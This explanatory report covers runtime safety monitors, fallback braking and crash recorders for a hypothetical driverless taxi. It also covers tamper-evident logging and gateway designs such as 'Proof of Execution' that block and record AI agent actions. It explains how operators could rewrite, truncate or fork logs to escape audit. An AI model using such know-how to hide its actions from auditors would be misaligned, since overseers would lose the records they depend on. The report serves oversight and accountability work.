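A monitor can have perfect information about the road and still use an inaccurate model of the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues tested this with their cruise control, whose monitor had exact data from the simulator. They made some cars heavier, put some on a slope and weakened the response of others. A monitor that assumed one standard car kept the required gap throughout 74.4 per cent of 2,400 test runs. One that adjusted its assumptions during the drive did so in 94.3 per cent, and one that allowed for eight combinations of weight, slope and response did so in 99 per cent. None of the runs ended in a collision. The last monitor was the most cautious, but it needed more computing time than the adaptive one.

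The RSS formula has the same weakness. If the car ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum gap at 72 km/h is 48 metres. A taxi that kept the 43 metres from the earlier calculation could, in the worst case, hit the car at about 23 km/h. On snow the error may be much larger. If the taxi can brake at only 2 metres per second squared and the car ahead at 4, the taxi needs a gap of 76 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or snowy roads, but the monitor can use them only if it has information about the snow.

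### How caution blocks traffic

A regulator could try to solve this by assuming the worst case, in which the car ahead can stop instantly. At 72 km/h, the taxi would then need a gap of 68 metres instead of 43. With cars 5 metres long, a lane of such taxis could carry just under 1,000 vehicles an hour instead of about 1,500, and human drivers would keep cutting into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow.

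In a small simulator experiment, Bansal and colleagues show that a safety layer can prevent crashes but also stop a car unnecessarily. They made a driving model miss a parked obstacle, with no other traffic present. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the model crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the model completed every run without the layer but only one in ten with it, because the layer could not tell which lane the obstacle was in and kept stopping the car.

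The researchers then let the safety layer use the lane markings the AI detected, and the car completed seven runs out of ten. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using the output of unverified software. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable here because finding lanes does not depend on finding obstacles, so a failure of obstacle detection alone still cannot cause a crash. But if lane and obstacle detection fail at once, their version is riskier than a safety layer that ignores the AI.

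In the *AutoAgent0* tests, braking whenever the car broke an RSS distance rule cut the share of successful routes from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. But a check can prevent collisions without slowing the car much. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing a geometric collision check from a planner raised the number of collisions on 36 simulated routes from 10 to 17, while the distance driven hardly changed. A precise check on a planned path may therefore hinder driving much less than a general instruction to brake when in doubt.

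False alarms are one obstacle to approving each output in advance. *LSRE* (2025) tested a learned risk detector on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, and it wrongly reported danger in 8.29 per cent of video frames. Requiring more persistent signs of danger cut this to 0.98 per cent. At ten frames a second, that would still mean about 350 false alarms an hour, though many might be consecutive frames of the same event. Waiting for confirmation also takes time, and a car at 72 km/h travels 6 metres during a 0.3-second delay.

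### When the fallback is dangerous

A monitor may correctly reject a plan but still cause a crash with its fallback action. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 72 km/h with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the fallback is to brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 7 metres per second squared, that car will hit the taxi at a closing speed of about 38 km/h. If the taxi braked at 4 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind would stop in time with the same response. The fallback should therefore brake only as hard as the danger ahead requires, and a false alarm should never trigger full braking.

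In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flight-tested a program on a modified F-16 fighter. The program continually calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup, which avoids an abrupt switch between them. In the tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a minimum and maximum altitude and a boundary in the airspace.

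The aircraft passed all 14 test points. In one, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late to the corrected commands. The test shows that the method can work on a full-sized aircraft, but the boundaries were fixed and the pilot had plenty of room to turn. A taxi between a lorry and a cycle lane has less room to manoeuvre, and the people around it move.

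The monitor and the fallback may also fail together with the AI. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case must examine any shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. For the taxi, the evidence should include stops on snow, because the fallback is most likely to take over when snow begins, and a braking command that works on dry asphalt could make the taxi skid.

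## What must the recorder store?

If the taxi skids while its fallback is stopping it on snow, an investigator has to work out from the taxi's recorded data whether the AI, the monitor or the brakes were at fault, because marks on the road won't show this.

A crash on a dry road can be just as hard to explain. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. It begins to brake 1.5 seconds later, at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. A graph of its speed would reveal the late braking but not the reason, because several faults would produce the same graph:

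- The detector did not report the pedestrian for more than a second.
- The detector reported the pedestrian at once, but the prediction software expected them to step back.
- The planner first chose to steer round the pedestrian, then changed to braking when it was too late.
- The software commanded the brakes in time, but a fault delayed them.

Faults in perception, planning and control need different repairs, so the investigator needs a record of what the system perceived, planned and commanded. The record should also show whether the automated driving system (ADS) or a person was driving, and which software version was running. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended format for such records, points out that without a human driver, the ADS may be the only source of information about what happened.

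### Crash recorders in ordinary cars

Most new cars already have an event data recorder (EDR). A US federal rule, Part 563, specifies what an EDR must record if a maker chooses to fit one. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the 2006 version required data such as speed, braking and throttle position to be recorded twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. The agency later found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions or those in which a vehicle left the road. In December 2024 it raised the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

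At 50 km/h, the old rule gives an investigator one reading every 7 metres over the last 69 metres before the crash, compared with one every 1.4 metres over the last 278 metres under the new rule. A brief touch on the brakes could fall between two readings under the old rule but would probably appear under the new one.

In May 2026 NHTSA replaced its original compliance deadline of September 2027 with a gradual schedule. A quarter of a large carmaker's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. NHTSA estimates that the change will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

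The dispute over the deadline was mainly about hardware. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that the change needed only minor software updates and a little more memory. It was probably right about the memory, since 100 four-byte readings taken ten times a second for 20 seconds fill only 80 kB. But an EDR copies its readings from temporary to permanent memory in a crash, which may also cut the power. Suppliers said copying more data takes longer and may require larger capacitors for backup power, and hence a new circuit board and housing.

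An EDR may record nothing at all when a car hits a pedestrian. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the international rule for EDRs in cars and vans, requires a recording in any of three situations:

- The vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys.
- A device that protects people outside the vehicle activates, such as a bonnet that springs up.

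If the taxi weighs 2,000 kg and the pedestrian 75 kg, the impact at 29 km/h slows the taxi by about 1 km/h. Hard braking slows it by another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so the total is well below the 8 km/h threshold. Unless the taxi has a pop-up bonnet or something similar, its EDR need not save the crash. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of their work for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) warn that conventional EDRs can miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists for this reason. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, would add data on such collisions and increase the sampling rates.

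### A log of who was driving

Even a perfect EDR would show only how the car moved, not whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, therefore requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD makes an entry when the lane-keeping system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry includes the date, the time to within a second, the vehicle's software identification number and, where relevant, the reason for the event, such as the driver turning the wheel.

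Chen and Hynd explain that under Britain's new law, a record that the ADS was in control would place legal liability on the company behind it rather than the person in the driver's seat. A driver may grab the wheel less than a second before a crash, so two entries can have the same timestamp. The regulation requires the log to show which came first.

The software number may not identify the exact version, because it changes only with a new or extended approval. The log also contains no record of what the system perceived, so if the taxi never detected the pedestrian, the first relevant entry might be the collision. This would be a bigger problem for a city taxi than it was for lane-keeping systems, which the regulation originally limited to roads without pedestrians.

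### What Regulation No. 185 adds

Regulation No. 185 extends the DSSAD to vehicles like the taxi. The requirements are in its Annex 8 and in Annex 6 of the parallel global technical regulation (GTR), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data. The recorder logs time-stamped events such as switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and starting a fallback response. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it also saves a time series (repeated measurements) of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

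The time series must include images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. An earlier draft did not specify whether images were compulsory, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts agreed in April 2026 that they were. In the example crash, the taxi hits the pedestrian 2.3 seconds after they leave the kerb. The images would also cover the 4.7 seconds before that first step and might show the pedestrian waiting to cross, when a careful driver might have slowed down. The images after the collision would show whether the taxi stayed where it stopped.

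Images are most useful when the recorder also stores a list of the objects the software detected. If a camera image shows a pedestrian in the road a second before the list includes them, the detector was late. The investigator can examine the prediction, the plan and the brakes instead if the pedestrian was on the list from the start. In February 2026 the experts approved a definition of detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

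This record is still better suited to explaining crashes than to checking whether a fleet stayed within its limits. If the taxi fails to detect snow, it does not record that it left the ODD, and without a collision or another trigger it need not save the images that would have shown the snow.

Near misses raise a similar problem. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. With a threshold of one second, for example, the taxi travelling at 50 km/h would save a recording whenever it came within 14 metres of someone in its path. Such recordings could expose a slow detector before anyone was hurt. But a low threshold would miss some close calls, while a high one might fill the memory with ordinary encounters on narrow streets. In March 2026 the experts concluded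 that they still had to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it under a second phase of work.

The experts have also put off deciding what an EDR should record in an automated vehicle, because it may record some of the same data as the DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Dutch paper from November 2026 on future EDR work includes the survival of data in a fire after a crash. That would matter for an electric taxi, whose battery could burn for hours.

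China has its own compulsory standard for these recorders, *GB 44497-2024* (2024). It took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026, before Regulation No. 185 applies. It covers data recording, storage and retrieval, as well as security and crash resistance. A company using the same taxi in Shenzhen and Paris would have to satisfy both sets of rules, perhaps with one recorder that could export its data in two formats.

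### Recording a robot's decisions

Vehicle rules grew out of crash research and focus on motion and control. Robotics researchers started by asking how to find out why a robot acted as it did. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued for the "ethical black box", the robot recorder that Falco's group later adopted. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

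The draft has three types of record. One identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another gives the number and dates of the stored entries. The rest are operational entries, which can contain sensor readings, camera images, sound clips and the robot's decisions, each with a code and a reason. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues admit that this one-way flow conflicts with another use they have in mind, because a robot that answered "Why did you just do that?" would have to read from its own black box.

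The draft separates what the robot told each motor to do from what the motor did. The same distinction would help with the taxi. If the software requested braking at 7 metres per second squared and the taxi slowed at only 4, an investigator would examine the road surface and the brakes. If the software requested only 4, the fault would probably be in the software.

However, the fields for sensors, motors and decisions are all optional, so a robot could comply with the draft and record almost nothing that would explain an accident. The reasons recorded for decisions also need careful interpretation. If a robot follows written rules, the reason can name the rule that applied. A neural network does not produce a reason unless someone builds software to generate one, and that explanation may not match what happened inside the network. For example, the taxi's log might give "pedestrian ahead"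 as the reason for braking when the network had reacted to a shadow.

| Recorder | Who was driving | What the system perceived | What it decided or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Not recorded | Not recorded | Speed, braking and throttle before a crash |
| DSSAD under Regulation No. 157 | Each change between driver and system | Not recorded, except a detected collision | Requests to take over and emergency manoeuvres |
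| DSSAD under Regulation No. 185 | Each time the system is switched on or off | Images and sensor information around a trigger | Fallback responses, and vehicle motion around a trigger |
| Ethical black box | The draft assumes that the robot controls itself | Sensor readings, images and sound, all optional | Motor commands, decisions and reasons, all optional |

### How much data is that?

Recorders save so little partly because raw sensor data takes up a lot of space. The following estimates assume that, ten times a second, the taxi records 100 signals, such as speed and requested braking, and ten numbers for each of 50 detected objects. Each number takes four bytes. Eight cameras each produce ten compressed 200 kB images a second, and all the sensors together produce 1 GB of raw data a second.

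| What the taxi saves | 14 seconds | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signals | 56 kB | 115 MB |
| 50 detected objects | 280 kB | 576 MB |
| Compressed images | 224 MB | 461 GB |
| All raw sensor data | 14 GB | 28.8 TB |

Nobody is likely to keep all the raw data from a large fleet. Uploading one taxi's eight-hour shift would take 64 hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. It therefore makes sense to save raw data and images only for the seconds around a trigger.

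Signals and detected objects take little storage. A taxi that worked eight hours every day could keep all 100 signals for a year in 42 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. There is little technical reason to save them only around crashes, and a continuous log could show whether the taxi had ever exceeded 80 km/h or left its mapped roads. An authority that wants to audit those limits should ask for a continuous log. To check the ban on driving in snow, it could also ask for one image a minute from a single camera, which would take less than 100 MB per shift.

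### Speed and accuracy

Saving data also takes time, and the taxi can't wait for it. Cooper and Levy argue in *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) that automated vehicles face a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A computer that waits for more sensor readings sees the road more accurately but has less time to act. They want policymakers to have tools for assessing how each maker has handled this trade-off, both to write safety standards and to establish responsibility after an accident. A recorder could help by saving when each sensor reading arrived and when the system acted. An investigator could then tell whether the taxi braked late because it was waiting for a second sensor to confirm the first.

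The recorder involves the same trade-off. If the driving software waited for each entry to be saved in permanent memory, the log would be complete, but at 50 km/h the taxi would travel almost 3 metres during a 200-millisecond delay. Writing entries to a temporary buffer avoids this delay, but if the recorder empties the buffer once a second and a crash cuts the power, the log could lack the last 14 metres before the impact. A capacitor could power the recorder long enough to save the entries still in the buffer.

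Mismatched clocks cause subtler errors. The taxi's cameras and brakes may have separate computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian at 0.30 seconds and the brakes receive a command at 0.40 seconds. If the camera computer's clock is 0.15 seconds fast, the log will show braking before detection, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that something else made the taxi brake. The maker has to synchronise the clocks closely or record the difference between them.

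### What replay can explain

Engineers can rerun a crash on a computer if they have enough data. They load the software version that was in the taxi, give it the saved sensor data and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the outputs match, the engineers can change one thing at a time. For example, if the taxi braked hard on an empty road, they might remove a shadow from the camera images. If the software brakes every time with the shadow and never without it, the shadow contributed to the braking.

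This experiment doesn't show why the network reacted to the shadow. The network may have treated the shadow as a pedestrian or a hole in the road, or reacted to it only in combination with a nearby kerb. Editing the image can also leave traces that change the network's response. If the taxi uses one network for everything from image to path, there may be no label such as "pedestrian" to look up. The experiment can show what the output depended on in one scene, but engineers can only infer how the network would respond to a different shadow.

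Replay may also fail to reproduce the original output. Some networks carry information over from earlier images, so the saved data has to start early enough to include them. Small differences in timing between computers can change which reading the software uses. The network may have received raw pixels, while the recorder kept compressed images. The 14 seconds of images under Regulation No. 185 are enough for a person to see what happened but may not be enough for an exact replay. An investigator who needed an exact replay would probably depend on more detailed logs that the maker had chosen to keep.

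Testing a repair is harder still. Engineers might find that a new detector reports the pedestrian a second earlier in replay. The taxi would then brake earlier, and from that moment it would be further back than the recorded images show. A simulator has to generate the rest of the scene, including how the pedestrian might have responded to the slowing taxi. The earlier detection comes from real data, but the claim that the taxi would have stopped in time depends partly on the simulator.

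### Privacy and retention

The record most useful to an investigator could also reveal where people go. UNECE's rule for ordinary event data recorders (EDRs) excludes the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, the date and time of an event, sound, and video. The EU has required such recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

Without a date, an investigator can use the recorder's count of how many times someone has switched the car on to help connect a recording to a crash. If the count was 4,210 at the event and 4,211 at the download, the recording is probably recent. But because the EU's EDR stores neither locations nor dates, it can't show whether the taxi was on a mapped road, and investigators can't compare its data with a weather report. It therefore can't show on its own whether the taxi obeyed two of its three limits.

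This exclusion makes sense for a private car, whose movements reveal details of its owner's life, but less sense for a driverless taxi, because the company has to know where its vehicles are to run the service. With taxis, passengers need protection because the log records their journeys, and passers-by need it because their faces appear in the images. A regime could keep the taxi's position but store passengers' names separately, and blur faces unless an investigator needs them.

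Access to the data is also disputed. In its comments on the draft GTR, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the text let "authorized entities" obtain DSSAD data without defining them or specifying what legal process they would need. It also objected to showing location data on the vehicle's infotainment screen. Draft guidance now covers part of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle with controls for a human driver would display when the system was switched on or off, with access to those times subject to data protection rules. Other data would be retrievable through a connection that follows a public standard.

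The alliance also worries about litigation. It fears that safety cases, incident reports and recorder data would together give lawyers an unprecedented amount of evidence, and it wants limits on how courts can use internal safety analyses. This worry has some basis, since a company may stop writing down its doubts if it expects them all to appear in court. But recorder data is different from an engineer's candid memo. If courts could not see it, an injured pedestrian would have little other evidence of what the taxi did.

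Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an event data recorder (EDR) belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception, such as a federal safety investigation, to access it. The law protects private motorists from insurers who want their data, but it also gives a taxi company that owns its vehicles control over evidence about them.

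The recorder also needs enough storage to keep records until someone asks for them. UNECE's rule requires an EDR to have room for at least three events. New events can overwrite old ones, except for serious crashes such as those that set off an airbag. For the DSSAD, Regulation No. 157 mentions one country's estimate that 2,500 entries correspond to six months of use. A taxi that made two entries on each of 25 daily trips would reach 2,500 in 50 days, so if a passenger complained after three months, the entries for that trip might be gone.

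Keeping everything for longer would conflict with data protection law, which in the EU requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Setting different retention periods for different data would reduce the conflict. The taxi company could keep speed and braking signals for several years, because they take up little space and reveal little about anyone once the passengers' details are removed. It could delete routine images within days and keep any images from a collision until the investigation and any court case were over.

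### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 lists specific contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Other provisions require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

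These duties do not apply directly to the taxi, because the act puts motor vehicles and civil aviation on a separate list of products that already have their own EU approval rules. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI safety components for these products, it must take Article 12 and the act's other technical requirements into account. Under the act as passed in 2024, Article 12 does apply directly to high-risk AI in a medical device such as a scanner.

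Under the original timetable, the rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the taxi's maker would have a logging duty only once the Commission wrote one into the vehicle rules. Because the Commission would only be "taking into account" the logging requirement, it could decide how many signals and images the taxi must store and for how many months.

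## How can an auditor tell whether the record is complete and unaltered?

However much data the taxi has to store, the record is weak evidence if the company could have edited it first. Suppose the taxi reaches 86 km/h one evening, above its approved limit of 80, and an auditor later finds no sign of this in the log. There are four possible reasons:

- Someone changed the record afterwards, so that it now shows 79 km/h.
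- Someone deleted the record.
- The taxi never made a record, perhaps because the recorder had failed.
- The taxi recorded a false value, because a faulty sensor measured 79 km/h.

Cryptography can expose changes to the log and deletions from it. If an event was never recorded or a value was false when it was recorded, the log is still internally consistent, so an auditor usually has to compare it with other evidence to find the problem.

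### Linking and signing the records

The auditor's basic tool is the hash, the same kind of short value that identifies versions of the taxi's software. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a record of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone changes or removes record 500, the hash stored in record 501 no longer matches the record before it. To hide this, the person must recalculate the hashes in every later record. A computer can do this for a million records in about a second, so a chain by itself reveals tampering only if the person didn't recalculate these hashes.

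Digital signatures make the recalculation impossible for anyone without the right key. The recorder holds a private key, a secret number it uses to calculate a signature for each record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. If a mechanic changed the speed in a signed record, the signature would no longer match the record. The auditor must get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

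If the recorder signs each record separately, a deletion goes unnoticed because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. The signatures therefore also need to cover the links between records in the chain.

### Checking one record in a million

Confirming that a particular record belongs to a long hash chain takes a lot of data. An auditor who has the final hash of a chain of one million records also needs a hash for every record after the one being checked. For a randomly chosen record, that is about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 MB.

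To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root.

Suppose a log has eight records and the auditor, who already has the root, wants to check record 3. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, record 3 is in the log and nobody has altered it since the program calculated the root.

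Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight records, and 20 are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A proof that one of a million taxi records is in the log therefore takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report a similar saving for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that it contained a given event, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB. *Right to History* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that uses a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain for the same reason.

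An auditor can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. If the taxi had four records on Monday and eight by Tuesday, Tuesday's root is the hash of Monday's root joined to the combined hash of records 5 to 8. An auditor who kept Monday's root needs only that combined hash to confirm against Tuesday's root that the first four records are unchanged. If the log has not exactly doubled, the auditor needs a few more hashes. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls this a consistency proof.

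A tree protects only the data that went into it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) models web-certificate logs with a tree that covers some fields of each certificate request but not the full certificate chain behind it, so an auditor can hold the log's operator liable only for those fields. The taxi's log would have a similar weakness if the tree covered speeds and positions while the camera images were stored separately. The company could then swap an image without changing the root, unless each record included the hash of its image.

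### Why an outsider must keep the root

None of this stops a taxi company that holds the private key and the only copy of the log from rewriting the log. To hide the evening at 86 km/h, it could delete the record, renumber the rest, build a new tree and sign the new root. Every check would succeed, because the auditor would have nothing older to compare the new log with.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the taxi hits someone, the company could discard the last minute of records and present a log that stops before the collision. If the recorder had signed a root where the shortened log ends, the company would not need the signing key, because that signature would still be valid.

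The remedy is for an outside witness, such as the regulator or an insurer, to receive signed roots as the taxi produces them. Once the witness holds a root, the company can't change or delete any record the root covers without someone being able to prove it. The witness doesn't need the records themselves. A root and a typical signature total 96 bytes, so a taxi that sent them once a minute would transmit about 46 kB in an eight-hour shift.

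The records made since the last root are unprotected, and after a crash they matter most. The taxi should therefore send an extra root as soon as it detects a collision, although it may have no mobile signal in a tunnel.

Crosby and Wallach treat the operator of the log as completely untrusted, so their scheme needs at least one honest auditor. Someone must also check often, because an operator who knows that nobody will examine a record can tamper with it without being caught. A witness that stores the roots but never requests a proof would soon stop deterring tampering.

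A dishonest company could also keep two logs, showing the regulator one that omits the speeding and its insurer the full one to support a claim for repairs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a paper about public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, calls this a partition attack. Each log looks consistent to the auditor who sees it, so the auditors have to compare roots, or the company has to publish every root where everyone sees the same one.

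| Method | Does it expose a changed record? | Does it expose a deleted record? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Yes, unless someone recalculates the later hashes | In the middle of the log, with the same exception, but not at the end |
| Signatures that cover the chain | Yes, unless the forger has the private key | In the middle, with the same exception, but not at the end |
| Merkle tree | Yes, if the auditor has the original root | Yes, if the auditor has the original root |
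| Outside witness | Yes, once it holds a root that covers the record | Yes, including at the end, once it holds such a root |

Instead of relying on a witness, the maker could lock the private key in a chip that signs records but never reveals the key. Crosby and Wallach note that such hardware must then withstand an attacker with complete physical access, which a taxi company has because its vehicles are in its own garage every night. Other recorders replace their key at short intervals and erase the old one, so a hacker who breaks in at three o'clock cannot forge records from two o'clock. But a company that planned to cheat could have copied the first key before the taxi left the depot.

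Some designs store the log on a blockchain. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) considers this impractical for single small devices because many computers must communicate and agree before each entry is final. A simpler scheme, in *Accountability of Things* (2023), publishes one root for each period and issues receipts proving that an entry was recorded. The data needed to detect tampering stays the same size however many entries there are. For a fleet whose regulator is willing to store roots, a blockchain would probably add overhead but little extra protection.

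### Missing events and false entries

If the recorder was off when the taxi reached 86 km/h, the log has no entry for that moment and no broken link to reveal the omission. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with something the recorder does not control. If the log accounts for 180 km in a day but the odometer has advanced by 212, 32 km are missing. Fares and charging records could show when the missing trips took place. The recorder could also make an entry every second, even when nothing happens, so that a failure shows up as missing entries.

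False entries are harder to find because the log contains whatever the taxi reported. If the perception software misses falling snow, the recorder can store "clear", sign it and send the root to a witness within a minute. The auditor can then prove only that the taxi reported clear weather at that time. Crosby and Wallach accept that a dishonest source could "insert garbage", and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or alter an entry once the log has accepted it. An auditor could detect a false entry by comparing it with a weather service's records or the taxi's camera images.

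### The gap between acting and recording

An event can also be missing from the record if the system acts before saving the entry to permanent storage, for example when a crash cuts the power while the entry is still in a temporary buffer.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of closing this gap. His prototype checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns each decision with a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record had reached permanent storage when the decision was returned. The results below are from tests on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers and requests of about 2 kB.

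| What the system does before it replies | Median delay | Slowest 1 per cent take at least | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, with no record | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1.7 million |
| Also signs a record, without waiting for storage | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waits until the record is in storage | 16 ms | 30 to 34 ms | About 242 |

Waiting for storage made the system more than 100 times slower. Extra workers did not help, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. The median delay was about 4 ms with one worker and 32 ms with eight, so most of the 16 ms in the table is queueing time.

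A taxi that saved one decision every tenth of a second would have no such queue. At 50 km/h it would travel about 6 cm during a 4 ms wait, which seems acceptable for a record that survives a crash. But storage in a vehicle may be slower than in a new computer, and Beshane tested a simple text-matching rule on one machine. It would be safer to let emergency braking start immediately and wait for storage only before less urgent decisions, such as crossing the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry.

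The prototype stops working if it fails to save a record, because skipping one would leave a gap in the numbering. This is reasonable for an office system, but in a moving taxi, a full disk would have to trigger a planned roadside stop.

Receipts can also let customers help detect deleted records. If a passenger's phone kept a signed receipt for each trip, the passenger could ask to see the matching record, so the company would risk being caught if it had deleted it. Beshane groups stored records into Merkle trees for this purpose. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 ms, and checking that one record belonged to it took about 4 microseconds.

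Beshane also withdraws claims from his previous paper on the system, which described a zero-knowledge proof (a method of proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the data) that would run in the background. The released prototype did not reproduce the performance reported in that paper, and the proof component was a dummy. Beshane removed it and now presents the overhead of safe storage as unavoidable. He also states that a signature cannot prove that an AI model, or even the policy check, ran correctly. The new prototype has no outside witness, so its operator could still restore an older copy of the whole log or show different versions to different people.

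### Refusing to act without a record

If a system cannot act until it has made a record, no action should go unrecorded. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, apply this idea to AI agents that use software tools. They work for AlphaBitCore, a company, and their design has four main components:

1. A planner, which is the AI, proposes an action.
2. A gateway checks the action against a "contract" that lists what the agent may do and for how long, and then signs a decision to allow or deny it.
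3. A recorder seals a signed entry for the action and links it to the previous one.
4. An effector carries out the action, but only after it receives confirmation that the entry is sealed.

Only the effector holds the passwords or keys needed to make lasting changes. In the taxi, the contract would contain the map, the speed limit and the ban on driving in snow. If the planner requested 86 km/h, the gateway would reject the request, much as a runtime monitor would, and the recorder would log the rejection.

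Afterwards, a separate program checks that the contract was valid, that every action had permission and that no refused action had any effect. It also checks that the chain is intact and that the saved inputs match those needed to replay the events. It issues a certificate only if every check passes.

In a prototype, the design added about 2.7 ms to each task, which made the shortest task 66 per cent slower but a batch of 50 parallel tasks only 4.4 per cent slower. Sealing a record took 0.8 ms of this. That is much quicker than the 4 ms Beshane measured with a single worker, but Rhodes and Kang do not say whether their recorder waits for the record to reach permanent storage. If it doesn't, a power failure could erase the record of a completed action.

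Rhodes and Kang also tested each type of attack 10,000 times, including deleting entries, reordering them and bypassing the gateway. The checker rejected every altered record and no genuine one. They note that this result follows from the design, since a deleted entry always breaks the chain. They did not test an attacker who had stolen a key.

Their mathematical guarantee limits the chance that an execution passes every check despite breaking the rules:

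chance ≤ f + r + d + c

Here f is the negligible chance that someone forges a signature or finds two records with the same hash. The other probabilities depend on how well the company runs the system: r is the chance that an action goes unrecorded, d is the chance that a decision used an input nobody declared, and c is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The guarantee also assumes that the system has a single gateway and that nobody has stolen the gateway's or the recorder's key.

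Suppose technicians can drive a taxi from a maintenance laptop without going through the effector, and do so on one trip in 10,000. Then r is at least 0.0001, and stronger cryptography cannot reduce it. An auditor should spend less time on the signatures and more on finding out who else can operate the motor and brakes.

The design is harder to justify for vehicles than for office software, because a taxi must brake even if it cannot record the command, while an office agent can safely refuse to make a bank transfer it cannot record. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which are the events investigators most want to see. A certificate would also not show whether the contract was sensible or the inputs were true.

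### What vehicle rules require

Vehicle rules are much less specific than these designs. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles calls for "adequate protection against manipulation" of stored data, including erasure, and its only example is "an anti-tampering design". An authority could accept a sealed box, which would stop a passenger from physically tampering with the recorder but would not stop a company engineer with the right software from altering the data.

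The regulation also requires protection from unauthorised access under UN Regulation No. 155, the rule on vehicle cybersecurity. That helps against hackers, but the taxi company's own staff may be authorised. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft guidance on Regulation No. 185 also covers data stored "on or off the vehicle", and a seal on the taxi's recorder would not protect a copy on the company's server.

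Some rules partly address completeness. UNECE's rule for event data recorders requires the entry "complete data recorded" to read "yes" after a crash test. This shows that the recorder finished saving the event, but it doesn't show whether the data changed afterwards.

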